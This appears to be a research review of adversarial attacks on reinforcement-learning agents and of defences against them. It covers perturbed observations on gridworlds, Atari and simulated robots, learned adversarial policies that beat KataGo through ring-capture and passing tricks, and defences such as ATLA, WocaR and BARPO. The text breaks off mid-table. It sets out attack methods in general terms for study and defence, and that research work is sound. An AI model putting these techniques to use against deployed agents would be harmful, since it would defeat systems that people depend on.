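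A learned attacker is a neural network and isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested newly trained robots against this attacker and a more recent learned one, PA-AD. On Ant, the older attacker lowered the return to −1,398 and PA-AD lowered it to −3,107. On Hopper, the older attacker did more damage, lowering the return to 79, compared with 823 for PA-AD. A gradient-based attack also did slightly more damage than PA-AD on Hopper.

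### When no memoryless policy is best

Without an attacker, there is always a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, with a three-state example, that under attack there may be no such policy. The states form a circle, and in each one the agent can stay or move to the next. The agent earns 1 point for moving in state 1 and for staying in states 2 and 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point on every step is worth 100 in total. The attacker can report any of the three states to the agent as the current one.

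The table gives each policy's value under the worst-case attacker. The first four rows come from the paper, and the others follow from the same rules.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times out of ten, at random | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
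| Pick 0, 1 or 2 moves at random, make them, then stay | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Stay once, move if there was no reward, then stay | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The policy that is perfect without an attacker gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can always report a state that makes it choose the wrong action. The coin toss does better because it doesn't depend on the reported state, so the attacker can't influence the action.

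No memoryless policy is best from all three states. Such a policy would have to do as well as "always stay" from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay there whatever state the attacker reported. The attacker can report state 1, so the agent would also have to stay when it sees state 1. It would then earn nothing if it really were in state 1, where the coin toss earns 50.

The theorem rules out only a policy that is best from every state at once, so the designer can still look for the policy with the highest average across starting states. If all three starting states are equally likely, "always stay" averages 66.7 and the fair coin averages 50.

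### What memory adds

The last two policies in the table use memory. One only counts its own moves but guarantees more than any memoryless policy can from all three states. The other also tracks whether it received a reward, which lets it recover almost the full 100 points. But a deployed agent may not receive rewards, and the standard definition of an agent's history includes only observations and actions.

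An agent can also detect a false report by using its past observations and actions. Suppose it walks along a corridor of numbered cells, and an attacker can report either the true cell or one next to it. The agent is told it is in cell 4, so it must be in 3, 4 or 5. It moves right, to 4, 5 or 6, and is told cell 4 again, which rules out 6. After another move right, it must be in 5 or 6. If it is told cell 4 a third time, it can only be in 5, though an agent without memory would have treated all three reports alike.

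If an attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which observations give incomplete information about the state. The best policy for such a process generally depends on the past. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used a standard solver to find such a policy for their gridworld. It needed a memory with only eight possible settings, and it earned nearly the full reward against the attacker that had trapped the memoryless agent. But they computed the policy for that one attacker, so a new attacker that knew the policy might still succeed.

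The problem is harder if both sides can adapt. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) presents the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria between an attacker and an agent with memory. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested an agent that uses memory more cautiously. As in the corridor, the agent keeps a list of every cell it could be in. It then takes the action whose lowest value across those cells is highest. On the 5 × 5 grid, this raised the average return under attack from −612 to −435. But without an attacker, the average return fell from 7.35 to −687, and about 70 per cent of episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

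The corridor helps to explain why the agent did worse without an attacker. If the agent moves right from cell 4 and receives true reports of cell 5 and then cell 6, three cells always remain possible. True reports may not shorten the list of possible cells as false ones do. On the grid, the agent considered an average of 3.6 cells possible without an attacker and 2.5 under attack. The grid was so small that even a few possible cells often made every move towards the gold look dangerous.

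In a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift the reported position by only half a step, memory worked much better. The ordinary agent averaged 4.1 without an attacker and −18.1 against a learned one, while the cautious agent with memory averaged 3.7 and 1.3. The same cautious rule without memory averaged −0.6 without an attacker and −28.2 against the learned one, so the protection came from combining caution with memory. The agent with memory could calculate exactly how its moves changed its position, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

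### Recurrent networks under attack

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in them, rather than keeping an explicit list of possible states. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared robots with and without this kind of memory, using a common recurrent network called an LSTM. They trained some robots without an attacker. For others, they alternated between training the robot and training an attacker. For each combination of robot and training method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The table gives that agent's lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

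| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, memory | Trained with attacker, no memory | Trained with attacker, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory made little difference to robots trained without an attacker, and HalfCheetah did slightly worse with it. Training on only accurate observations doesn't reward a robot for checking them against each other. Among the robots trained with an attacker, memory clearly helped on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but the difference on HalfCheetah is within the noise of 50 test episodes.

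Russo and Proutiere had found a benefit from memory without such training. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, their learned attack reduced a memoryless agent's performance by 50 per cent and a recurrent agent's by 17 per cent. On CartPole, the reductions were about 16 per cent for the memoryless agent and 14 per cent for the recurrent one. They tested only one recurrent agent per task, and the attacker may have been trained against a different agent.

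Agents with memory are also harder to test fairly. The argument that the worst attacker solves an ordinary decision process relies on the agent reacting only to the current report. If the agent has a memory, the attacker also needs to know what is in it. In tests by Venkatesh and colleagues, the cautious agent scored −435 against attackers that could see its list of possible cells, and a much better −159 against attackers that could not.

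### A policy that is best with and without an attacker

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that cases like the three-state example are exceptional. They assume that the attacker can only report states that have the same best action as the true state. An agent that takes the best action for the reported state then also takes the best action for the true state, so the policy that is best without an attacker is also best with one.

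The proof is sound, but the assumption is very strong. If each state in a line is close enough to the next for the attacker to swap them, and neighbours must share a best action, then the whole line must share one. The assumption can therefore hold for every state only if groups of states with different best actions are separated by gaps larger than the perturbation budget. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, avoid the need for such gaps by limiting the attacker to reports that preserve the best action. That limit makes the result true almost by definition, so its practical value depends on how often a real attacker could break the limit.

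They show that this is possible only within distance ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the correct Q-values jump. They estimate that the share of such states shrinks as ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions. That estimate is right for ties at isolated points. But if Q-values change smoothly, every path from a region where "up" is best to one where "down" is best must contain a tie. The ties then form a boundary, and the vulnerable band around it shrinks only in proportion to ε. In a square with sides of length 1 and ε = 0.01, a single tie point affects about 0.04 per cent of the area, while a straight boundary across the square affects 2 per cent.

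A mistake near a smooth boundary loses the agent little reward, because the two actions are almost equally good there. But an attacker can steer the agent back to the boundary and make it repeat the mistake, as on the 5 × 5 grid.

Atari games come much closer to meeting the assumption. Moving the ball by a pixel usually changes some parts of the picture by many grey levels, so an attacker limited to one level cannot turn one real frame into another. In 2024, Li and colleagues trained DQN-style agents with this limit in mind. Under a ten-step gradient attack, their Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21, and their Road Runner agent scored 48,230, down from 49,500 without an attack. The tests did not include a learned attacker, so the worst-case scores may be lower.

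If Pong has a policy that is safe in this sense, ordinary training evidently fails to find it, since the standard DQN agent's score fell from 21 to −21 in the same tests. Li and colleagues explain this by the difference between average and maximum error. Suppose a network's Q-values are correct except at very narrow spikes, and an attacker can move any observation onto one. The average error is tiny and the agent plays almost perfectly when it isn't attacked, but every observation is vulnerable. If the largest error is small enough, only observations near a true boundary remain vulnerable. DQN minimises an average error, so training can leave such spikes in place.

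The remaining danger comes from pairs of states that the attacker can make look identical. The attacker can do this whenever it is allowed to report the same observation for both, so the two states can be up to twice its budget apart. On a grid where the attacker may report a neighbouring cell, this applies to any two cells that share a neighbour. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so every state has countless others that it can be confused with. If two such states require different actions, no memoryless policy can guarantee the right action in both, whether it is stored in a table or a network. The agent can tell the states apart only if its earlier observations and actions rule one of them out.

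## Can an agent be beaten without tampering with its observations?

An opponent can beat a very strong agent using only legal moves, even if the agent observes the game perfectly, by steering play towards positions that the agent rarely encountered in training and misjudges. The best-studied case is KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any professional but lost 97 per cent of its games against an opponent that human beginners can beat.

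An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2020 on simulated humanoids that wrestled each other or kicked a ball at a goal. The victims had learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. In these tasks an attacker can often win by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. But the victims were less capable than people, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a far more capable agent would resist attack better. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public.

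### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Only about one in a hundred is legal, because a group without liberties cannot stay on the board, which leaves about 10^170 positions. The KataGo network that Wang's team attacked has about 46 million weights, judging by the 33.4 billion operations it uses to evaluate one position. (Nearly all its weights belong to convolutions, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition at every point.)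 That is 27 times as many as DQN has, but there are still more than 10^162 legal positions per weight. KataGo therefore evaluates almost any position by generalising from others.

The network has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo combines them in a tree search. It explores possible continuations one position at a time, and at each step it follows the move with the highest

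V + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average of the value estimates found so far beneath that move, p is the probability that the network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the sum of n over all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

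Researchers usually measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits it surpasses every human. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the same network for the values it averages and the moves it tries first.

### Training an opponent for one victim

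The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, so it had no gradients to follow. It learned by playing:

1. It started with random weights, in a network about a 48th of the size of KataGo's.
2. It played whole games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
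4. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to the latest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

Training the first attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, and it beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games. It induced KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed as well, which ended the game. After KataGo's last stone in these games, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent and its predicted winning margin was about 135 points on average, but its next move was the pass that led to a loss by 86 points.

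The researchers then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The first attacker lost every game against this version. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a completely different weakness that the unrepaired version also had. The table gives the new attacker's results against the unrepaired version. The new attacker used 600 visits per move.

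| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the second attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, but less than 2 per cent as many games. Much of that computing went into running KataGo's searches during those games.

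The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single scale of playing strength can describe all these results. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

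A weaker player can even be harder to exploit. As the attacker improved against the latest KataGo, it began losing more often to a very early version. The researchers' Go expert suspected that the early version was no better at recognizing the danger, but made so many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead that some happened to prevent the capture.

### A ring of stones that looks safe

The second attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could escape by capturing the group inside or by connecting the ring to safe stones elsewhere, but it plays on other parts of the board until it is too late.

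In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker began the small group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even someone with a few months' experience might have found. In a typical game, this estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

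Earlier in training, the attacker won by targeting large groups that were short of liberties, usually without a loop. KataGo could save those groups until the last moment, so a moderate amount of search was enough to defeat the attack. Loops worked better because KataGo's decisive mistake came several moves before the capture.

### Other programs and human imitators

The same weakness affects other Go programs. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should be superhuman. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should not win any of these games. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Wu tested positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and reported in comments on the LessWrong post *There are probably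 no superhuman Go AIs* that all three badly misjudged rings.

People can use the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He won even after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost unbeatable.

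In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in an ordinary match. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he had a two-stone advantage and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The deciding game was mostly a quiet contest for territory, so Shin seems to have won it by playing well, without a trick. Pelrine's victories required much less skill at Go, but he had to know where KataGo's judgement fails.

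### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began using hand-picked positions with rings to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 5.9 per cent of its games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 against the same network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute as its original training. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. It still captured rings, but built them along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

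In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: KataGo's training on hand-picked positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. They trained new attackers against each. The cost column gives the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a percentage of the computing used to train the victim.

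| Victim | Victim's visits | Attack | Attacker's cost (%) | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original ring | 10 | 97 |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6 | 91 |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | New ring | 13 | 65 |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | New ring | 13 | 27 |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 9 | 75 |
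| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 9 | 56 |
| Repeated rounds | 512 | Long ring | 5 | 81 |
| Repeated rounds | 4,096 | Final-round ring | 26 | 59 |
| Repeated rounds | 65,536 | Final-round ring | 26 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 512 | Original ring | 393 | 2.5 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | New ring | 467 | 78 |

(The cost for the 2022 network is 10 per cent here, not 14, because Tseng's team used a higher estimate of KataGo's training.)

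Training on hand-picked positions made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. The May 2024 network had trained on such positions for longer than the December 2023 one and lost more often. This does not prove that the extra training hurt, because the two networks faced different attackers.

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, the attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo offers two of its own, expecting to capture one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because one of the network's inputs marks exactly the moves this rule forbids. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

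Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it was training with (at 256 visits), and with moderate search it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But each time, the attacker could learn a variation on the ring that KataGo handled badly. The variations differed in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the small group inside, but people find them all about equally easy to stop.

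A newly trained attacker that had not played the intermediate versions beat the final network in 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The repeated training therefore gave some protection when KataGo searched more. It also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the original network won 66 per cent of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

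The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutions with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng's team trained one from scratch by self-play. By their estimate, it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker beat it occasionally, and after further training won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The high computing figures for this defence are somewhat misleading, because most of that computing had gone into the original attack on KataGo. The further training took only about three-quarters as much computing as training the transformer.

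Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this significantly lowered the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44 per cent. Tseng's team describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

In 2026, KataGo released a transformer-based network. The Go analysis company AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that the network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but this describes ordinary play. The newest KataGo network that Tseng's team attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how the transformer version would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

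### Rare positions, a local rule or too little search

Self-play is one likely source of the weakness because it seldom produces large rings. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, not counting rings that are already safe for other reasons. Even at that rate, KataGo's 57 million training games could have included tens of thousands. But when KataGo plays itself, both sides wrongly evaluate the ring as safe, so neither is likely to try to capture it. The results of those games would do little to correct the mistake.

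The effect of the hand-picked positions supports this explanation. Wu reported that within two months of adding them, KataGo's judgement of many ring positions had changed dramatically and was still improving. The first attack, which relied on passing, also suggests that unfamiliar positions matter more than network size. Near the end of those games, the attacker's network predicted the final score with an average squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. The attacker's network was much smaller but had trained on such games.

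According to Wu, KataGo fails on rings in particular because its network learned a local rule for counting liberties. Rarity alone does not explain the failure, since almost every Go position is new to KataGo. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each point on the board exchanges information mostly with its immediate neighbours at each layer. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count from the neighbour on one side and pass the total to the neighbour on the other side.

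Suppose 20 Go stones have three liberties between them, and no two stones share one. If the stones form a line, the count stops growing when it reaches the end, but if they form a ring, it continues around and counts the same liberties again.

| Steps | Count at the end of a line | Count at a stone in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 6 |
| 60 | 3 | 9 |

A group with nine liberties is usually in much less danger than one with three, so a network that counts this way would evaluate the ring as needing no defense. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included, which takes more capacity and rarely matters in normal games. Small rings are not a problem, because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

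Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general idea. The best evidence for it is that breaking the loop while leaving the inner group surrounded usually removes KataGo's mistake. Wang and colleagues made similar edits to positions, including some that changed the colour of a single stone, and found that the largest differences inside the network were in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This links those channels to the mistake but does not show that they count liberties.

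The vision transformer complicates Wu's explanation because it also misjudges rings, even though it does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play training is a likely remaining candidate. Their result shows that the weakness does not require convolution, but a transformer could still learn a similar shortcut if the shortcut works in nearly every training game. Before this experiment, Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

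The repeated rounds of training also fit the idea of a shortcut. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid one version at a time, such as rings in a particular corner. KataGo continued to beat earlier attackers, so it remembered those specific attacks without learning the general rule that would have protected it from the next one. Forgetting therefore does not seem to be the main problem, although one commenter on Wu's explanation suggested that the network would forget each old lesson when it learned a new one.

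A third possibility is that KataGo doesn't search far enough ahead to see the capture. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, suggested this for the gift attack and for the long-ring attack on the network trained in repeated rounds. Wu replied that the second of these is still a ring attack. More search certainly helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move with 1,600 visits, and gave it more:

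| Visits | Positions with a winning move, of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These positions came from games against an earlier attacker that had trained against opponents that searched little. The final attacker set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier attacker's wins. If a search considered ten options for each move, two more moves would mean 100 times as many sequences. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions chosen from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

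Limited search explains why KataGo fails to correct its network's mistake, but not why the network makes it. A beginner can see that the ring is in danger without calculating millions of continuations. KataGo needs that much search to see the danger only because its network gives the wrong value to every position on the way to the capture, and the search averages those values.

The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Self-play put little pressure on KataGo to learn how rings differ from other groups, the network learned a rule that works almost everywhere else, and the search relied on that rule until the capture was close. Wu's counting rule is the least certain part, and it does not explain the gift attack or the passing trick.

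### How this differs from sensitivity to pixels

Unlike an agent given an altered Pong frame, KataGo receives the true position, which results from legal moves by both players. Rounding the input or comparing it with earlier observations would not help, because there is no original observation to restore.

Go programs can also be sensitive to small changes of the kind used on Atari. In a 2022 study described by Wang's team, Lan and colleagues added two nearly meaningless moves to a Go position and made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 search visits. But an attacker who can place stones on the opponent's behalf has easier ways to win. The ring attacker cannot do this, and it also works against far more search.

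KataGo misjudges a whole class of positions involving rings of stones. People can recognise these positions and set them up in many ways, so an attacker does not need an exact pattern of stones. KataGo is also oversensitive to some small changes in these positions. Changing the colour of a single stone can break a ring and greatly alter KataGo's evaluation, even when the best move stays the same and the true score barely changes. Making the network less sensitive to such changes could still leave all of these positions with the same wrong value.

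## How do defences work, and what do they cost?

Most defences change the training objective so that the agent acts sensibly on both accurate and altered observations. They reduce the damage an attacker can do, but they protect only against the attacks their designers assumed, make training longer, and often make the agent perform worse when it is not under attack. Much of this drop in performance comes from how some methods search for a policy, and newer methods have reversed a large part of it.

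### Adding attacked observations to the training data

The earliest defences tried to fix the weakness by changing the training data. In 2017 Kos and Song, and separately Behzadan and Munir, attacked DQN agents during training and put the altered frames into the replay memory. Zhang and colleagues describe this approach as not very successful. They think the weakness on Atari lies mainly in the network, so it works better to directly limit how much the Q-values can change when a frame changes slightly.

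Pattanaik and colleagues tried a similar defence on simulated robots in 2018, using the gradient of the agent's estimate of future reward to choose the false observations. When Zhang's team tested a Hopper trained this way against six kinds of attack, the worst cut its return to 291, compared with 636 for a Hopper with no special training. The attacks used in training were too weak to prepare it for stronger ones.

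Training on attacked data can also fail to help when the agent stores its values in a table. In November 2026 Venkatesh and colleagues trained agents on their 5 × 5 grid while an attacker misreported the agents' positions. The updates still used the true position and the usual Q-learning target. Against attackers trained to beat this kind of agent, the agents averaged −564 points, little better than the −612 of ordinary Q-learning. The attacks changed which cells the agents visited during training, but not the values the updates aimed at. In testing, the agents still took the best action for whichever cell the attacker reported.

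### Penalising changes of action

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an allowed change to the observation alters the policy:

loss = ordinary loss + κ × max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The maximum is over every observation ŝ the attacker may report in place of s. D measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and κ (kappa) sets the weight of the penalty.

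DQN has Q-values instead of probabilities. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, gives the version for such agents:

penalty = max { max [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action the agent prefers on the accurate observation, and the inner maximum runs over all allowed ŝ and all other actions a. Suppose the agent prefers "up" in a Pong frame, but on the worst allowed altered frame it values "up" at 0.1 and "down" at 0.3. The penalty is then 0.2, and training raises the value of "up" relative to "down" on that frame. The penalty stops affecting training once "up" leads every other action by at least c on every allowed frame.

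To compute the penalty, the training program must find the worst altered observation. A search of a few gradient steps may miss it, which makes the penalty too small. Bounds from methods such as interval propagation cover every allowed observation, but they are usually too wide, so the agent is also penalised for changes that no attacker could cause. Both methods lengthen training.

The penalty is also computed separately for each decision. When it is based on action probabilities, it can be as large for a switch between two equally good actions as for a switch that makes a robot fall over.

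### Raising the worst-case value

Other methods raise the lowest value the agent could have under attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes two of them.

RADIAL, from 2021, uses bounds on the network's output to build a pessimistic version of the policy. It gives actions that turned out better than expected their lowest possible probability, and the others their highest. If a good action has a probability of 0.8 that an attacker could lower to 0.6, training uses 0.6. For DQN-style agents, RADIAL penalises overlap between the possible Q-values of two actions. It weights the penalty by the difference between the actions' ordinary Q-values, so there is no penalty for switching between two equally good actions.

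RADIAL still ignores how one mistake leads to another. WocaR, from 2022, trains an additional network to estimate the return over the whole future under attack. Its target is

y = r + γ min Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum runs over the actions that an attacker could make the agent take in s′. Suppose the attacker could make the agent go up or stay still, with worst-case values of 0.7 and 0.4, but could not make it go down, which is worth −0.9. Ordinary Q-learning would use 0.7 in its target, while WocaR uses 0.4. WocaR also penalises changes of action, with more weight in states where a wrong action would be most costly.

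### Training against a learned attacker

Finding the worst attacker for a fixed agent is a reinforcement learning problem, so a designer can train an attacker and then train the agent against it. Zhang and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA holds the attacker fixed while the agent learns from the attacker's false observations, then holds the agent fixed while the attacker learns to lower the agent's return, and repeats both steps throughout training. Because both learn from whole episodes, the agent can learn to avoid situations where a false observation would be harmful.

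The table gives each robot's return without an attack, followed by its lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Attacked observations | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Penalty for changed actions | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
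| Learned attacker | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Without attacks, the penalty did not reduce the returns of Hopper and Walker2d, but it halved HalfCheetah's. Training against the learned attacker alone helped Ant little, perhaps because the attacker has to learn how to change all 111 numbers in Ant's observation, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots. In a later version, PA-ATLA, the attacker's task is easier because it only chooses a harmful action. A gradient step then finds a false observation that leads the agent to take that action.

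The combination in the last row gave the best protection on every robot. It kept 94 per cent of Ant's ordinary return and 87 per cent of HalfCheetah's, so even in 2021 protection did not always greatly reduce ordinary return.

### The loss in ordinary play

In December 2025 Li and colleagues measured that sacrifice for the simplest form of robust training, in which the agent maximises only its return under the strongest attacker. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported results for the median agent, again using six kinds of attack.

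| Robot | Standard, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack | Break-even share of episodes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 44% |

On Ant, the worst attack lowered the robust agent's return by only 61 points, but robust training had already lowered it by 3,672. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the share of episodes that would have to come under the worst attack before the robust agent had the higher average return. On Ant, that share is 44 per cent. An operator who expects few attacks would therefore be better off with the standard agent, unless a single very bad episode is unacceptable.

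### How a strong attacker can stop learning early

Li's group argued earlier that the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy with one, provided the attacker cannot change which action is best. If that held for these robots, the two training methods would have the same best policy, and the large gap between their results would have to come from how they search for it.

Both methods search by gradient ascent, which raises the return by repeatedly making small changes to the weights. The search stops at a policy that no small change improves, even if a much better policy exists elsewhere. Li and colleagues call this a first-order stationary policy. They proved, under some smoothness assumptions, that both methods approach such policies, which may not be the best ones.

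The strongest attacker can create more of these stopping points. Suppose training would normally pass from policy A through policy B to policy C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return without an attack | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Return under the strongest attack | 18 | 5 | 80 |

Without an attacker, each step from A to B to C improves the return. Under attack, C is still by far the best policy, but B is fragile, so the return falls from A to B before it rises at C. Gradient ascent therefore stays at A, which is robust but performs badly.

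Li and colleagues built a decision problem with two states and two actions in which about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stopping point. In another constructed example, the robust policies form two regions that touch at a single policy, so a search that stays within robust policies can hardly get from one region to the other.

These examples prove that the problem can occur, but they don't show that it explains the results on Ant. A network with thousands of weights has many more ways around a valley than a two-state problem does. Some of the lost performance may also be unavoidable, because an attacker can often make two states look alike to a robot even when they call for different actions. The results of training against a weakened attacker are better evidence for Li's account.

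### BARPO's weaker attacker

BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation) has two levels. At the inner level, an attacker looks for the false observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, whether or not the change does harm. At the outer level, the agent learns to get as much reward as possible despite those observations.

Suppose one false observation makes the agent switch completely between two equally good actions, while another raises the chance of a fall from 1 to 10 per cent. The strongest attacker picks the second, whereas BARPO's attacker picks the first because it changes the policy more. Fragile policies therefore lose less return during training, and the drops in return between good policies become smaller. The 2020 penalty also measures how much the policy changes, but BARPO uses that measure only to choose the attack, so the agent is penalised for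 a changed action only if its return falls.

Compared with plain robust training, this change alone raised Ant's ordinary return by about 113 per cent and its return under the worst attack by about 61 per cent. On HalfCheetah the gains were 156 and 209 per cent. The full method also mixes in ordinary training without an attacker. The table compares the full method with three older ones, giving the ordinary return followed by the return under the worst attack.

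| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
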